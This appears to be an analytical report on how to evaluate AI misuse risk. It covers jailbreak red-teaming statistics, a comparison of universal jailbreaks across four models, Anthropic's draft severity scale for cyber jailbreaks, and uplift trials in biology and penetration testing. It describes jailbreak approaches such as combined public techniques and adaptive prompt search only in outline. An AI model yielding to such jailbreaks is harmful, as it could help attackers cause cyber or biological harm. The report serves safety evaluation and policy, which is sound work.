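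Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a success rate could be when every try so far has failed. If the tries are independent and each has the same chance p of succeeding, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after 300 tries with no successes, a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%, and after 3,000, below about 0.1%.

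The rule can produce reassuringly low estimates. According to CNAS (2026), a US think tank, Anthropic's defences had withstood 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming by January 2026 without a universal jailbreak. Applied mechanically, the rule would put the success rate below about 1 in 66,000.

But red-teamers learn from their failures, so their attempts are not independent tries with a fixed chance of success. They notice which wording gets a partial answer and build on it, so a hundred failures may be what makes the next attempt succeed. Some attacks automate this learning by querying the model repeatedly and adjusting the prompt after each response. In February 2026, a month after the milestone CNAS describes, the AI Security Institute developed one called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. No one could have estimated from the earlier failures how often this method would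 succeed, because it did not yet exist.

An attacker also needs only one reliable universal jailbreak. Once someone finds one, how often other prompts fail doesn't matter until the developer fixes the vulnerability.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

In August 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, published the most systematic public comparison of jailbreak resistance. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into complete attacks. They generated 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

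The team tested these attacks on requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber harm. To save money, it first tried each attack on eight requests per area and kept those that worked on at least half. It repeated the selection with 24 new requests, then tested the remaining attacks on a full set of 72. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in any one area.

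| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in each area |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in each area |

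The results for Grok and Gemini are strong evidence that their protections are weak. The techniques were simple and mostly public, and two competitors withstood all of them, so better protection was possible. The cost estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. Changing the assumptions behind the estimates altered the dollar figures but not the ranking of the models.

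Results of zero successful attacks are harder to interpret. Timm and colleagues used the rule of three to calculate the $14,200 minimum. They assumed the highest success rate consistent with finding nothing, then estimated the cost of a search at that rate. For 1,000 random attacks, the rate is about 0.3%. But the toolkit allows more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. The test could therefore have found nothing even if many thousands of those combinations were universal jailbreaks.

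The comparison shows how much a searcher's skill changes the success rate. Against Gemini, 1.8% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 46% of the expert's. A limit calculated from random attempts is therefore weak evidence about an expert's success rate. The expert also failed against Fable 5 and Sol, which is more reassuring, but that was one person choosing from a fixed set of techniques.

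FAR.AI excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses because they would have been too expensive to run at this scale. Adaptive attacks produced nearly all the confirmed harmful answers in the automated study of Anthropic's models, including the 620 from Fable 5. Those answers aren't a universal jailbreak, but they show that it was easier to get harmful answers from Fable 5 than FAR.AI's result of zero might suggest.

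GPT-5.6 Sol is an even clearer warning. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) note in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a universal jailbreak had gotten Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, also co-authored the comparison that found no universal jailbreak. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article from the security vendor Penligent, reports that the AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before Sol's launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long hacking tasks and did not seem to reduce the model's skill.

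OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks that the institute reported. FAR.AI tested the public version in July, by which time OpenAI may have fixed the vulnerabilities. Or an adaptive attacker may still have been able to exploit them, and FAR.AI's fixed prompts missed them. The published results don't show which explanation is correct. GPT-5.5 has a similar record. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, but the institute had developed one in six hours.

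The two organisations also use different standards for "universal". FAR.AI required success on 75% of requests in one area of harm, in ordinary chats. The institute's GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks where the model acted over many steps. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a third standard, used in a public contest in February 2025, where entrants had to get answers about weapons through eight successive levels. Decision-makers told that a jailbreak is universal should ask which requests it unlocked and how often it worked.

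FAR.AI's grading software adds further uncertainty. Its grades matched those of human reviewers on 89% of a 600-answer sample, and it rarely labeled a harmless answer harmful. But it missed 24% of real successes overall and 33% in biology. If it missed a third of successes evenly across attacks, one that worked on every biological request would score only 67%, below the 75% bar. The misses can't have been that even, because the same method found ten universal biological jailbreaks in the older Grok 4.3. Still, the finding of no biological jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 is less reliable than a finding of no cyber jailbreaks would be, because the software missed only 11% of real cyber successes.

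The human reviewers were red-teaming experts, not chemists or biologists, and they judged whether answers were specific and relevant rather than whether they were true. Some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, an effect known as the "jailbreak tax". Timm and colleagues cite newer research suggesting that the tax disappears as models become more capable. Even so, their comparison measures safeguard failures, and other tests are needed to measure how dangerous the answers are.

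### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with other companies. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a provisional level.

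| Axis | What the assessor judges | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Other tools or models can already do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks it works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
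| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise the level if they think the formula understates the risk, but they may not lower it. Reasons to raise it include an exceptionally dangerous output, a weakness with no quick fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with others.

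*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the CJS scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration, taken from common tutorials, of SQL injection (a standard attack on databases) is rated CJS-0.

Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used software library Log4j, shows how the rules work. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. It became public in December 2021 and received the maximum severity rating of 10, according to *Unraveling Log4Shell* (2025). Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model into finding this flaw at different times.

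Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found Log4Shell in December 2021, so the capability gain is high and the assessor goes on to the remaining axes. If the jailbreak can find only this flaw, its breadth score is zero, because the scale gives no points to a technique that works on a single vulnerability. That holds the total down. But Anthropic allows the level to be raised when an output is grave enough, and its own example is an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. Without that discretion, the formula could underrate a jailbreak that found one of the worst software flaws on record.

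Now suppose the same jailbreak finds Log4Shell today. Every security scanner already detects that vulnerability, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model did the same thing in both cases, but the score is lower because other tools have improved and an attacker no longer needs the jailbreak to find Log4Shell. The vulnerability still threatens computers that nobody has fixed.

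The zero rule makes capability gain the most important judgement on the scale. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could reproduce everything in the Amazon report, that jailbreak would be CJS-0. But if an assessor wrongly gives a dangerous jailbreak zero for capability gain, neither the other three axes nor the ban on lowering scores can correct the mistake. This matters more while companies grade jailbreaks of their own models.

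0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a jailbreak a higher score when it works on more models, on the grounds that it affects more products. The CJS scale, by contrast, lowers the capability gain when weaker models can do the same task. The two approaches are compatible because how widely a technique works is a separate question from what its output adds. A prompt that unlocks ten models could be a serious problem for the whole industry even if none of them is more capable than the tools attackers already have.

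Resilient Cyber argues that a jailbreak score also needs context. The same technique is much more dangerous against a model that controls a company's live systems than against a customer-service chatbot. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the 0-to-10 scale for software flaws that inspired Anthropic's draft, has a similar limitation. US federal agencies no longer set repair deadlines mainly by its scores, partly because the scores leave out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. A CJS score would help a decision-maker understand a jailbreak, but it couldn't determine the release decision alone.

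### Does the scale suit biology?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want developers to create equivalents for other catastrophic risks. A biology version would require more than new examples.

Discoverability carries over easily from the cyber scale to a biological one, since a public jailbreak is equally easy to find whatever its subject. Capability gain is harder to carry over, because the cyber scale emphasises whether a jailbreak helps experts as well as novices. In biology, a large part of the concern is that a model could help a novice do what previously required an expert. A biological scale should therefore give a high score to a jailbreak that turns novices into competent attackers, even if experts would learn nothing from it.

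Breadth also needs a different meaning for biological attacks. A broad hacking technique works against many kinds of target, but a biological attacker might need only one suitable pathogen. That attacker would still have to complete many steps, and a jailbreak that helped with only one of them might leave the hardest work undone. A biological assessor should therefore measure breadth by how much of the work needed for an attack the jailbreak helps with, rather than by how many pathogens it works for.

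The CJS measure of weaponization mostly concerns skill with language models, meaning how much prompting and retrying the attacker needs. In biology, the larger obstacles may be obtaining materials and doing laboratory work. A jailbreak that works instantly could still leave an attacker months from a usable weapon, and a biological scale would need to score that remaining work separately.

The baseline also changes differently in cybersecurity and biology. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, observes that new software flaws constantly appear while people fix old ones. A jailbreak that finds a particular flaw can therefore lose its value quickly. Biological knowledge usually stays useful longer, and no software update can protect a population from a pathogen. Publishing the same information elsewhere could still reduce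 a jailbreak's capability gain to zero, but the information would remain dangerous.

### When one output is enough

One output can sometimes justify blocking a release without a large study. Luck is unlikely to explain a model finding a critical software flaw that specialists had missed, as they had missed Log4Shell, so one confirmed discovery is strong evidence of a rare capability. An alarming paragraph is much weaker evidence because almost any model can produce one.

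When a model finds a software flaw during a red-team test, the flaw and the model need separate responses. Whoever maintains the software needs to fix the flaw immediately, whatever happens to the model. The decision to withdraw the model depends on whether it can find more such flaws and whether users can get it to do so. If the model found the flaw in a test without safeguards, and a skilled team can't repeat the result on the protected version, limited release might still be reasonable. If an ordinary user can repeat it, the developer should restrict access while investigating, even if the technique works only occasionally.

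Stopping a release because of one output is easier to justify in biology, where the harm may be irreversible. Suppose independent specialists agree that a model has given correct instructions for a mass-casualty weapon, and that these add substantially to public sources and leave the reader few difficult steps. It would make little sense to wait for a high success rate, because one success could be catastrophic. Nobody could confirm the instructions by building the weapon, so the specialists' judgement would have to suffice. An answer that was merely frightening, or that correctly explained only one easy step, would not meet these conditions.

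A gravely harmful output is most useful as evidence before release, when the developer can still keep it from reaching anyone else. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this after release, so it should withhold the weights if testers can extract such an output by any realistic method, including further training.

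## Uplift studies: design and results

Few demonstrations are serious enough to settle a release decision on their own. For the rest, a decision-maker needs to know how much better people do with the model than without it, and an uplift study measures this most directly. Researchers have published only a few large ones. In biology, people with AI models have done far better on computer-based tasks, but the gains in a real laboratory have been small and uncertain.

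### Ratios, differences and odds

The uplift ratio U is performance with the model divided by performance without it. Subtracting the second from the first gives a difference in percentage points. The two measures can rank risks in opposite orders.

| | Success without the model | Success with the model | Ratio | Difference | Extra successes in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.1% | 0.4% | 4 | 0.3 points | 3 |
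| Task B | 20% | 40% | 2 | 20 points | 200 |

The model raises the success rate by a larger ratio on task A but by a much larger difference on task B. The difference is the better guide to harm because it converts directly into extra successes. But a success at task A might cause a pandemic, while a success at task B might yield a stolen password. Task A becomes the greater danger once each success does about 67 times as much damage as a success at task B. A decision-maker therefore needs the success rates with and without the model and an estimate of the harm per success. A claim of "fourfold uplift" alone provides neither.

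Ratios also work poorly as limits when many people can already do the task. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to plan a trial around the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, and give a fivefold increase as an example. If more than 20% of people succeed without the model, a fivefold increase would require a success rate above 100%, so no model could reach a limit set at that level.

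Some studies report an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success in two groups. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reported that novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, repeats the 4.16 as though it were a multiple of accuracy. The error is modest here but grows at higher success rates. For example, a rise from 50% to 80% has an odds ratio of 4, although the success rate is only 1.6 times as high.

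Organisations define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Security Institute uses the term for bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI has sometimes used it for the improvement from one model version to the next. Uplift figures in two companies' safety reports may therefore measure different things.

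### Choices in designing a trial

A trial's results apply only to people like its participants. Most biology trials recruit novices, although critics doubt that novices are the right people to test, and "novice" can cover a range of experience. In the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues describe, which the research non-profit Active Site ran, half of the participants studied biology-related subjects, though none had more than two weeks of practice in the main techniques. The task also has to suit the participants. If most of them could do it without the model, the model has little room to help, and if nobody can do it even with the model, the trial will find no uplift, however capable the model is.

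The control group can usually use the internet but not AI, and the ban on AI is hard to enforce. Active Site blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the laboratory network. Four of the 76 people in its control group still admitted to occasional AI use, though excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use a search view without AI summaries and tracked activity on their own platform, but they could not rule out AI use elsewhere. Vaccaro and colleagues want a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. This shows whether people add anything to the model's work or just pass on its answers.

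Researchers must decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. If they do, a low score might reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability. Active Site used models without safety classifiers. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on, and 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. Some questions may never have triggered a refusal, so this figure is not a jailbreak success rate.

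Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they have to use a safe task as a substitute. Active Site chose exercises that share techniques with dangerous work, including the production of a virus that does not cause disease. It also simplified some of the work and supplied a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial did not test whether a novice could obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring how well performance on one safe task predicts performance on similar ones, and trusting the substitute only if it explains at least a quarter of the variation. That is a low threshold, and researchers would still have to judge how well results on a safe task carry over to a dangerous one.

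Choosing how to define success also involves a trade-off. Completing a whole workflow is the measure closest to the real danger, but so few novices manage it that the numbers may be too small to interpret. Measuring intermediate steps provides more data, but it is less certain what the results mean. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recommend dividing the work into independent segments so that participants who fail one can still attempt the next.

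When a trial has several tasks, many steps and various subgroups, researchers have many chances to find an effect by luck or overlook an inconvenient one. They guard against this through preregistration, which means recording their main measure and planned analysis before they see the results. Active Site registered its trial before participants began, and its detailed analysis plan before anyone on the analysis team knew who had used AI. The scientists assessing the samples didn't know either. The team did change some details later, such as lowering the pass mark for virus production fivefold after the sessions had ended. Since the team still didn't know which group would benefit, the change is unlikely to have favoured either side.

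Publicly registering a study plan can be risky if the plan describes a dangerous method. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest that government AI institutes keep a confidential register of plans and review them before data collection begins.

### Two laboratory trials

In Hong and colleagues' trial, 77 novices had AI models plus the internet and 76 had only the internet. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and o3. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using AI. Between June and August 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions, working out for themselves how to do a warm-up exercise and four laboratory tasks. The three core tasks together imitate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

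| Task | Succeeded with AI and the internet | Succeeded with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did, compared with five in the internet group. The P-value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about 76% of the time.

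Most of the other results favour the AI group. It finished the cell culture task about six days sooner on average. The difference in success on that task narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059), but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session, at 80% against 62% (P = 0.025). One significant result among several comparisons is only suggestive. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent, because only people who complete an early step can complete a later one.

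After seeing the results, the team combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42. Given the model's assumptions, the true figure has a 95% chance of lying between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and the probability of at least some benefit is 85.5%. Pooling helps because it uses every participant's results on every task, but it also lets the easier tasks influence the estimate for the harder ones.

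The reversal on the main measure looks like the result of chance, because only nine people across both groups finished all three core tasks. One more finisher in the AI group would have made the two groups' rates nearly equal. If success on one task were unrelated to success on another, the rates in the table would imply that about 2% of the AI group and 1% of the internet group finished all three. The actual shares were higher in both groups, presumably because a few able participants succeeded at nearly everything.

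In an even smaller, earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees without laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also gave some help to participants who got stuck.

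The pilot was more informative about how AI helps and hinders people. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a nonexistent red button on the equipment. The o1 model avoided that problem, but its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should focus on such mechanisms and drop formal significance tests. That is good advice for designing safeguards, but choosing between release and delay still requires knowing how large the effect is, and a study of ten people can't show that.

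### Trials of planning and computer-based work

In the first well-known trials, people wrote plans or answered questions. Early in 2024, RAND found no significant difference between biological attack plans written with AI models and plans written with the internet alone. OpenAI gave threat-related biology tasks to 50 experts with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point accuracy scale, access to GPT-4 added 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and neither gain was statistically significant. RAND's participants ran into model refusals, while OpenAI supplied a research version of its model that refused less. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because models have improved so much.

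Anthropic's 2025 trials, in which graders scored novices' plans for acquiring a biological weapon, had a different result. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, people using that model averaged 63%, about 2.5 times the 25% average for people with only the internet. The finding contributed to the company's decision to release the model with stricter safeguards. Zhang and colleagues criticise such trials for having only about eight to ten participants.

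A plan's score also doesn't measure its probability of success. A plan that earns 63% of the marks may contain one error that makes it useless, and a 2.5-fold increase in marks doesn't mean 2.5 times as many successful attacks. Anthropic acknowledged in its report on an earlier trial that year that even the best plan included critical mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and two universities, ran a much broader study. They tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions to programming exercises that took up to 13 hours. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific and programming backgrounds, and typically did one long task each, either with or without AI.

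The novices with AI did better than the controls on seven of the eight sets. They scored 28% on a test of practical virology, compared with 5% for the controls, and 41% on a test about human pathogens, compared with 10%. They also outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert results, including the virology test (28% to 22%) and the pathogen test (41% to 31%). The experts scored higher on the fourth, general molecular biology, by 33% to 25%. But the experts had at most 30 minutes per question and no AI, so the study doesn't show that a novice with a model performs as well as an expert with the same model.

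Models alone often did better than novices using AI. On the molecular biology questions, one model alone scored 49%, nearly twice the score of novices with AI. Many participants would apparently have done better by copying the model's answers, so the trial may understate what a more skilful or more trusting user could obtain.

The study has several weaknesses. The same ten people produced all the written answers, and the researchers alternated their conditions by rule rather than at random. A few participants also found questions and answers from two of the sets online. These problems make the exact size of the gain uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain a fivefold gap on the virology test.

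Trials on 2026 models are scarce. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports one in which biologists with doctorates planned a catastrophic attack. They averaged 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, though graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that the company ran before releasing Beam, its first open-weight model. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but one Kimi user earned about 85% of that group's points.

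Reflection acknowledges that the sample was small and the result not statistically significant, yet it concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't establish that, because it compared the two models with each other and nobody worked without one. The results therefore don't show how much either model adds to internet access. Ten people are also too few to rule out a worrying success rate. If a model enabled one novice in ten to write a workable plan, a group of ten would include no successes about a third of the time.

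### A cybersecurity trial

Cybersecurity researchers can test the feared skill directly, because breaking into a simulated network harms nobody. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people for eight hours of penetration testing, which means authorised attacks on a computer system to find its weaknesses. They paired participants by experience, then gave a randomly chosen member of each pair an AI coding tool running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They chose that model partly because it seldom refused authorised work.

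The people with AI averaged 66 points for the weaknesses they found, against 27 for those without, and did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. They also got deeper into the network. Thirteen of the 20 reached weaknesses on internal machines, compared with three of the 20 without AI, a ratio of 4.3 and a difference of 50 percentage points. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that wide in favour of the AI group less than once in 600 trials. Forty people were enough to detect this effect because it was so large.

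Yu and colleagues also ran the model once on its own. It scored 76 points, more than the average person using it, but it never reached an internal machine. In this task people contributed something the model lacked, whereas Zhang and colleagues' novices often made the model's results worse. A tester without AI earned the highest score, 158. The model seems to have raised the typical tester's performance much more than the best tester's.

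The trial tested one model on one simulated network, and its participants were not criminals. Its control group worked without AI, which is becoming unusual. In a survey that Yu and colleagues ran alongside the trial, 95% of 167 people with penetration-testing experience had used AI tools for such work in the previous year. The trial therefore measures what AI adds to unaided work, but not what a new model adds to the AI tools people already have.

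Fifteen of the 20 people with AI attacked or scanned machines they did not have permission to test, compared with two of the 20 without it. This should worry defenders as well as regulators, because a company that hires AI-assisted testers may get more accidents along with more thorough tests.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no uplift"

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues aimed for 90% power. Based on pilot work, they expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. About 75 people per group are enough to detect a gap that wide. But far fewer people finished than expected, and at low success rates a trial of that size can detect only a very large relative increase.

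Suppose AI had truly raised the success rate from 6.6% to 22%, a gap of 15.4 percentage points. The standard error measures how far chance typically shifts the observed gap. With 76 people in each group, it would be:

√[(0.066 × 0.934 + 0.22 × 0.78) ÷ 76] ≈ 0.055, or 5.5 points

The true gap would then be 2.8 standard errors. The team tested only for an improvement, and a result would be significant if the observed gap exceeded about 1.6 standard errors. The observed gap would exceed that threshold 80% of the time if the true gap were about 2.5 standard errors, and 90% of the time if it were about 2.9. The trial could therefore reliably detect a rise to about 22%, more than three times the control rate, but not a much smaller one. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17.5% and a 36% chance of detecting a rise to about 12%.

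Five people in the internet group finished, so the AI group needed 13 finishers for a significant result. With 12, its success rate would have been 16%, more than double the internet group's 6.6%, and the finding would still have been "no significant difference". A trial would need roughly 280 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a large one. For the core tasks, the 95% confidence interval around the ratio ran from 0.24, which would mean AI cut success by three-quarters, to 2.62, which would mean it raised success from 6.6% to about 17%.

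Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test for claims of safety. Researchers choose in advance the largest uplift they would consider acceptable, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. The trial by Hong and colleagues would have passed with a limit of a fivefold increase but failed with a limit of a doubling, so it is good evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one.

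Specialists disagree about how strict the significance test should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. Under that threshold, the AI group in the Active Site trial would have needed 18 finishers instead of 13 for a significant result. Vaccaro and colleagues are more worried about missed dangers, so they keep the 0.05 threshold and ask for at least 95% power. The stricter threshold makes sense for building a reliable scientific literature, but in a release decision it would make a missed danger more likely unless the researchers recruited many more people.

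Even a precise finding of no uplift would soon be out of date, because it is weak evidence about more capable models. Active Site's participants used models from mid-2025 and got access to GPT-5 only in the last weeks of the trial. The results appeared in February 2026, and Anthropic released Fable 5 four months later. People are also becoming more practised at using AI. A finding of uplift lasts longer, because a stronger model with no better safeguards will probably help at least as much.

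### Why laboratory and computer results diverge

A computer-based task usually ends with an answer, which a model can supply, but laboratory work requires a person to produce healthy cells or a usable sample by hand. Active Site's participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, even in the group that had AI. Watching somebody handle cells may teach the technique better than reading instructions.

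Novices also struggle to recognise bad advice. In the molecular cloning task, models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, errors that an expert might have spotted. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to request the right ones.

Participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph could have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. METR, whose researcher Luca Righetti helped run the trial, warns that the trial may therefore underestimate how much models can help people in the real world. Using the models more doesn't seem to be enough on its own, though, because the heaviest users were not significantly more successful at cell culture.

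A result from Zhang and colleagues suggests another explanation. In a virology design exercise, they gave every participant the key scientific paper, and novices with AI scored 53%, while those without it scored 58%. The team suspects that providing the paper removed most of AI's advantage, which on other tasks had come from finding the right information. If so, AI would help less in a laboratory, where finding instructions is only part of the difficulty. The evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

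Long workflows also make gains harder to detect. If a model raises the chance of success at each of three steps from 30% to 40%, the chance of completing all three more than doubles, from 2.7% to 6.4%, but the difference is less than four percentage points. Researchers who counted only the people who completed all three steps would need about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

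The trials in the two settings also differed in their participants, tasks and duration, so the setting alone may not explain the difference in results. Nobody has published a large trial in which the same people do both digital and physical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* infers that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work, which fits the evidence so far. But the gap could narrow, because people who can delegate the handwork to machines will depend less on their own technique, and the same review reports that AI agents outperformed the median expert on laboratory-automation tasks.

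### Should blocking a release require a trial?

A regulator could require a trial to find uplift before anyone may block a release. This would prevent officials from withdrawing a useful model because of an alarming output that added nothing to what people could already do. It would also replace guesswork with measurement. Before the Active Site results came out, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. They badly misjudged both how hard the work was and how much AI would help. METR reports that the results led several people to lower their estimates of the risk.

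When models scored below experts on biology benchmarks, a company could cite the low scores as evidence of safety. METR argues that now that models beat experts on most of these benchmarks, a high score doesn't show whether a model would help a novice in a laboratory. METR also considers the Active Site trial affordable at $1.9 million, since the LAB-Bench benchmark cost an estimated $2.9 million to develop. It sees the shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than cost.

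The length of a trial is a more serious objection to the rule than its cost. Most releases would happen before a trial could finish, so requiring a regulator to wait for results before restricting an open-weight model would in effect permit its release. If a regulator required a new trial for each model, its decisions would always apply to the previous generation of models.

The rule would also reward weak trials. A developer that wanted to avoid a block could recruit 20 people, find no significant difference and present the result as reassuring. This would not require dishonesty, because small trials usually miss moderate effects. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study, one expert described existing trials of people working with AI as "really methodologically poorly designed and not controlled". That criticism is too harsh for the largest trials, but the rule would apply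 to the poor ones as well.

Existing trials also don't cover every danger. METR notes that Active Site addressed only one threat, a novice doing standard laboratory work. If blocking a release required a trial, the threats that are hardest to study, such as expert teams working on new weapons, would get the least protection.

METR's alternative is to run large trials about every six months, separately from any particular release, and use them to check whether the quicker tests are still a good guide. Once a team has recruited participants, it can add another model cheaply. But if everyone in the AI group can use every model, as in the Active Site trial, the results can't show which model helped. Using a separate group for each model would show this, but it would require many more participants.

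Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using forecasts between trials. Researchers would fit an equation that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, then run a new trial only when a new model's predicted uplift exceeded a preset limit. The idea is sensible, but there are too few trials so far to fit such an equation well, and the Active Site result suggests that a model with good benchmark scores may not provide uplift in a laboratory.

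Regular trials could work for a closed model because an official could restrict it on quicker evidence while the next trial was under way, then keep or lift the restriction depending on the result. A finding of no uplift should count in the model's favour only if the trial had enough participants to detect the smallest increase that would matter, included a control group without AI, and tested models at least as capable as the one awaiting release. Developers would also need to have safeguards ready beforehand. METR notes that recent classifiers for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a company that starts work only after a trial finds uplift will go months more without that protection.

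## Realistic attackers and evidence from actual misuse

A typical uplift trial pays novices to do a task that researchers chose. A real attacker chooses their own task, may work on it for months and may already be good at most of it. Researchers can study real attackers by running trials that imitate them or by examining what they have already done with AI.

### What makes a trial realistic

A realistic-attacker trial tries to match the feared attackers on five features.

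| Feature | Red-teaming | Ordinary uplift study | Realistic-attacker trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Experts at getting past safeguards | Usually novices | The same skills as the feared attackers |
| Motivation | Finding any failure | Payment for taking part | Strong reasons to succeed, such as a large bonus |
| Time | Hours to weeks | Fixed sessions | As long as the attackers would have |
| Resources | Whatever the testers have | Whatever the researchers supply | The attackers' likely budget and equipment |
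| Freedom to choose the method | Any way of making the model fail | A fixed task | Any route to the harmful goal |

Red-teamers can stop once they get a forbidden answer, but an attacker cares only about causing harm. The attacker might never need a jailbreak if a series of innocent-looking questions would work, and might use the model only for the one step they are stuck on. A red team can therefore find many failures that no attacker would bother with and still miss the help that would be most useful to an attacker.

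Researchers usually fix the task in an uplift study because this makes the groups easier to compare. They may also restrict other sources of help. Participants in the Active Site trial, for example, could read online forums but not post questions on them. A real attacker could ask strangers for advice under a false pretext. A more realistic trial would give both groups every other tool an attacker would have, but give only one group the model, so it would still isolate what the model adds.

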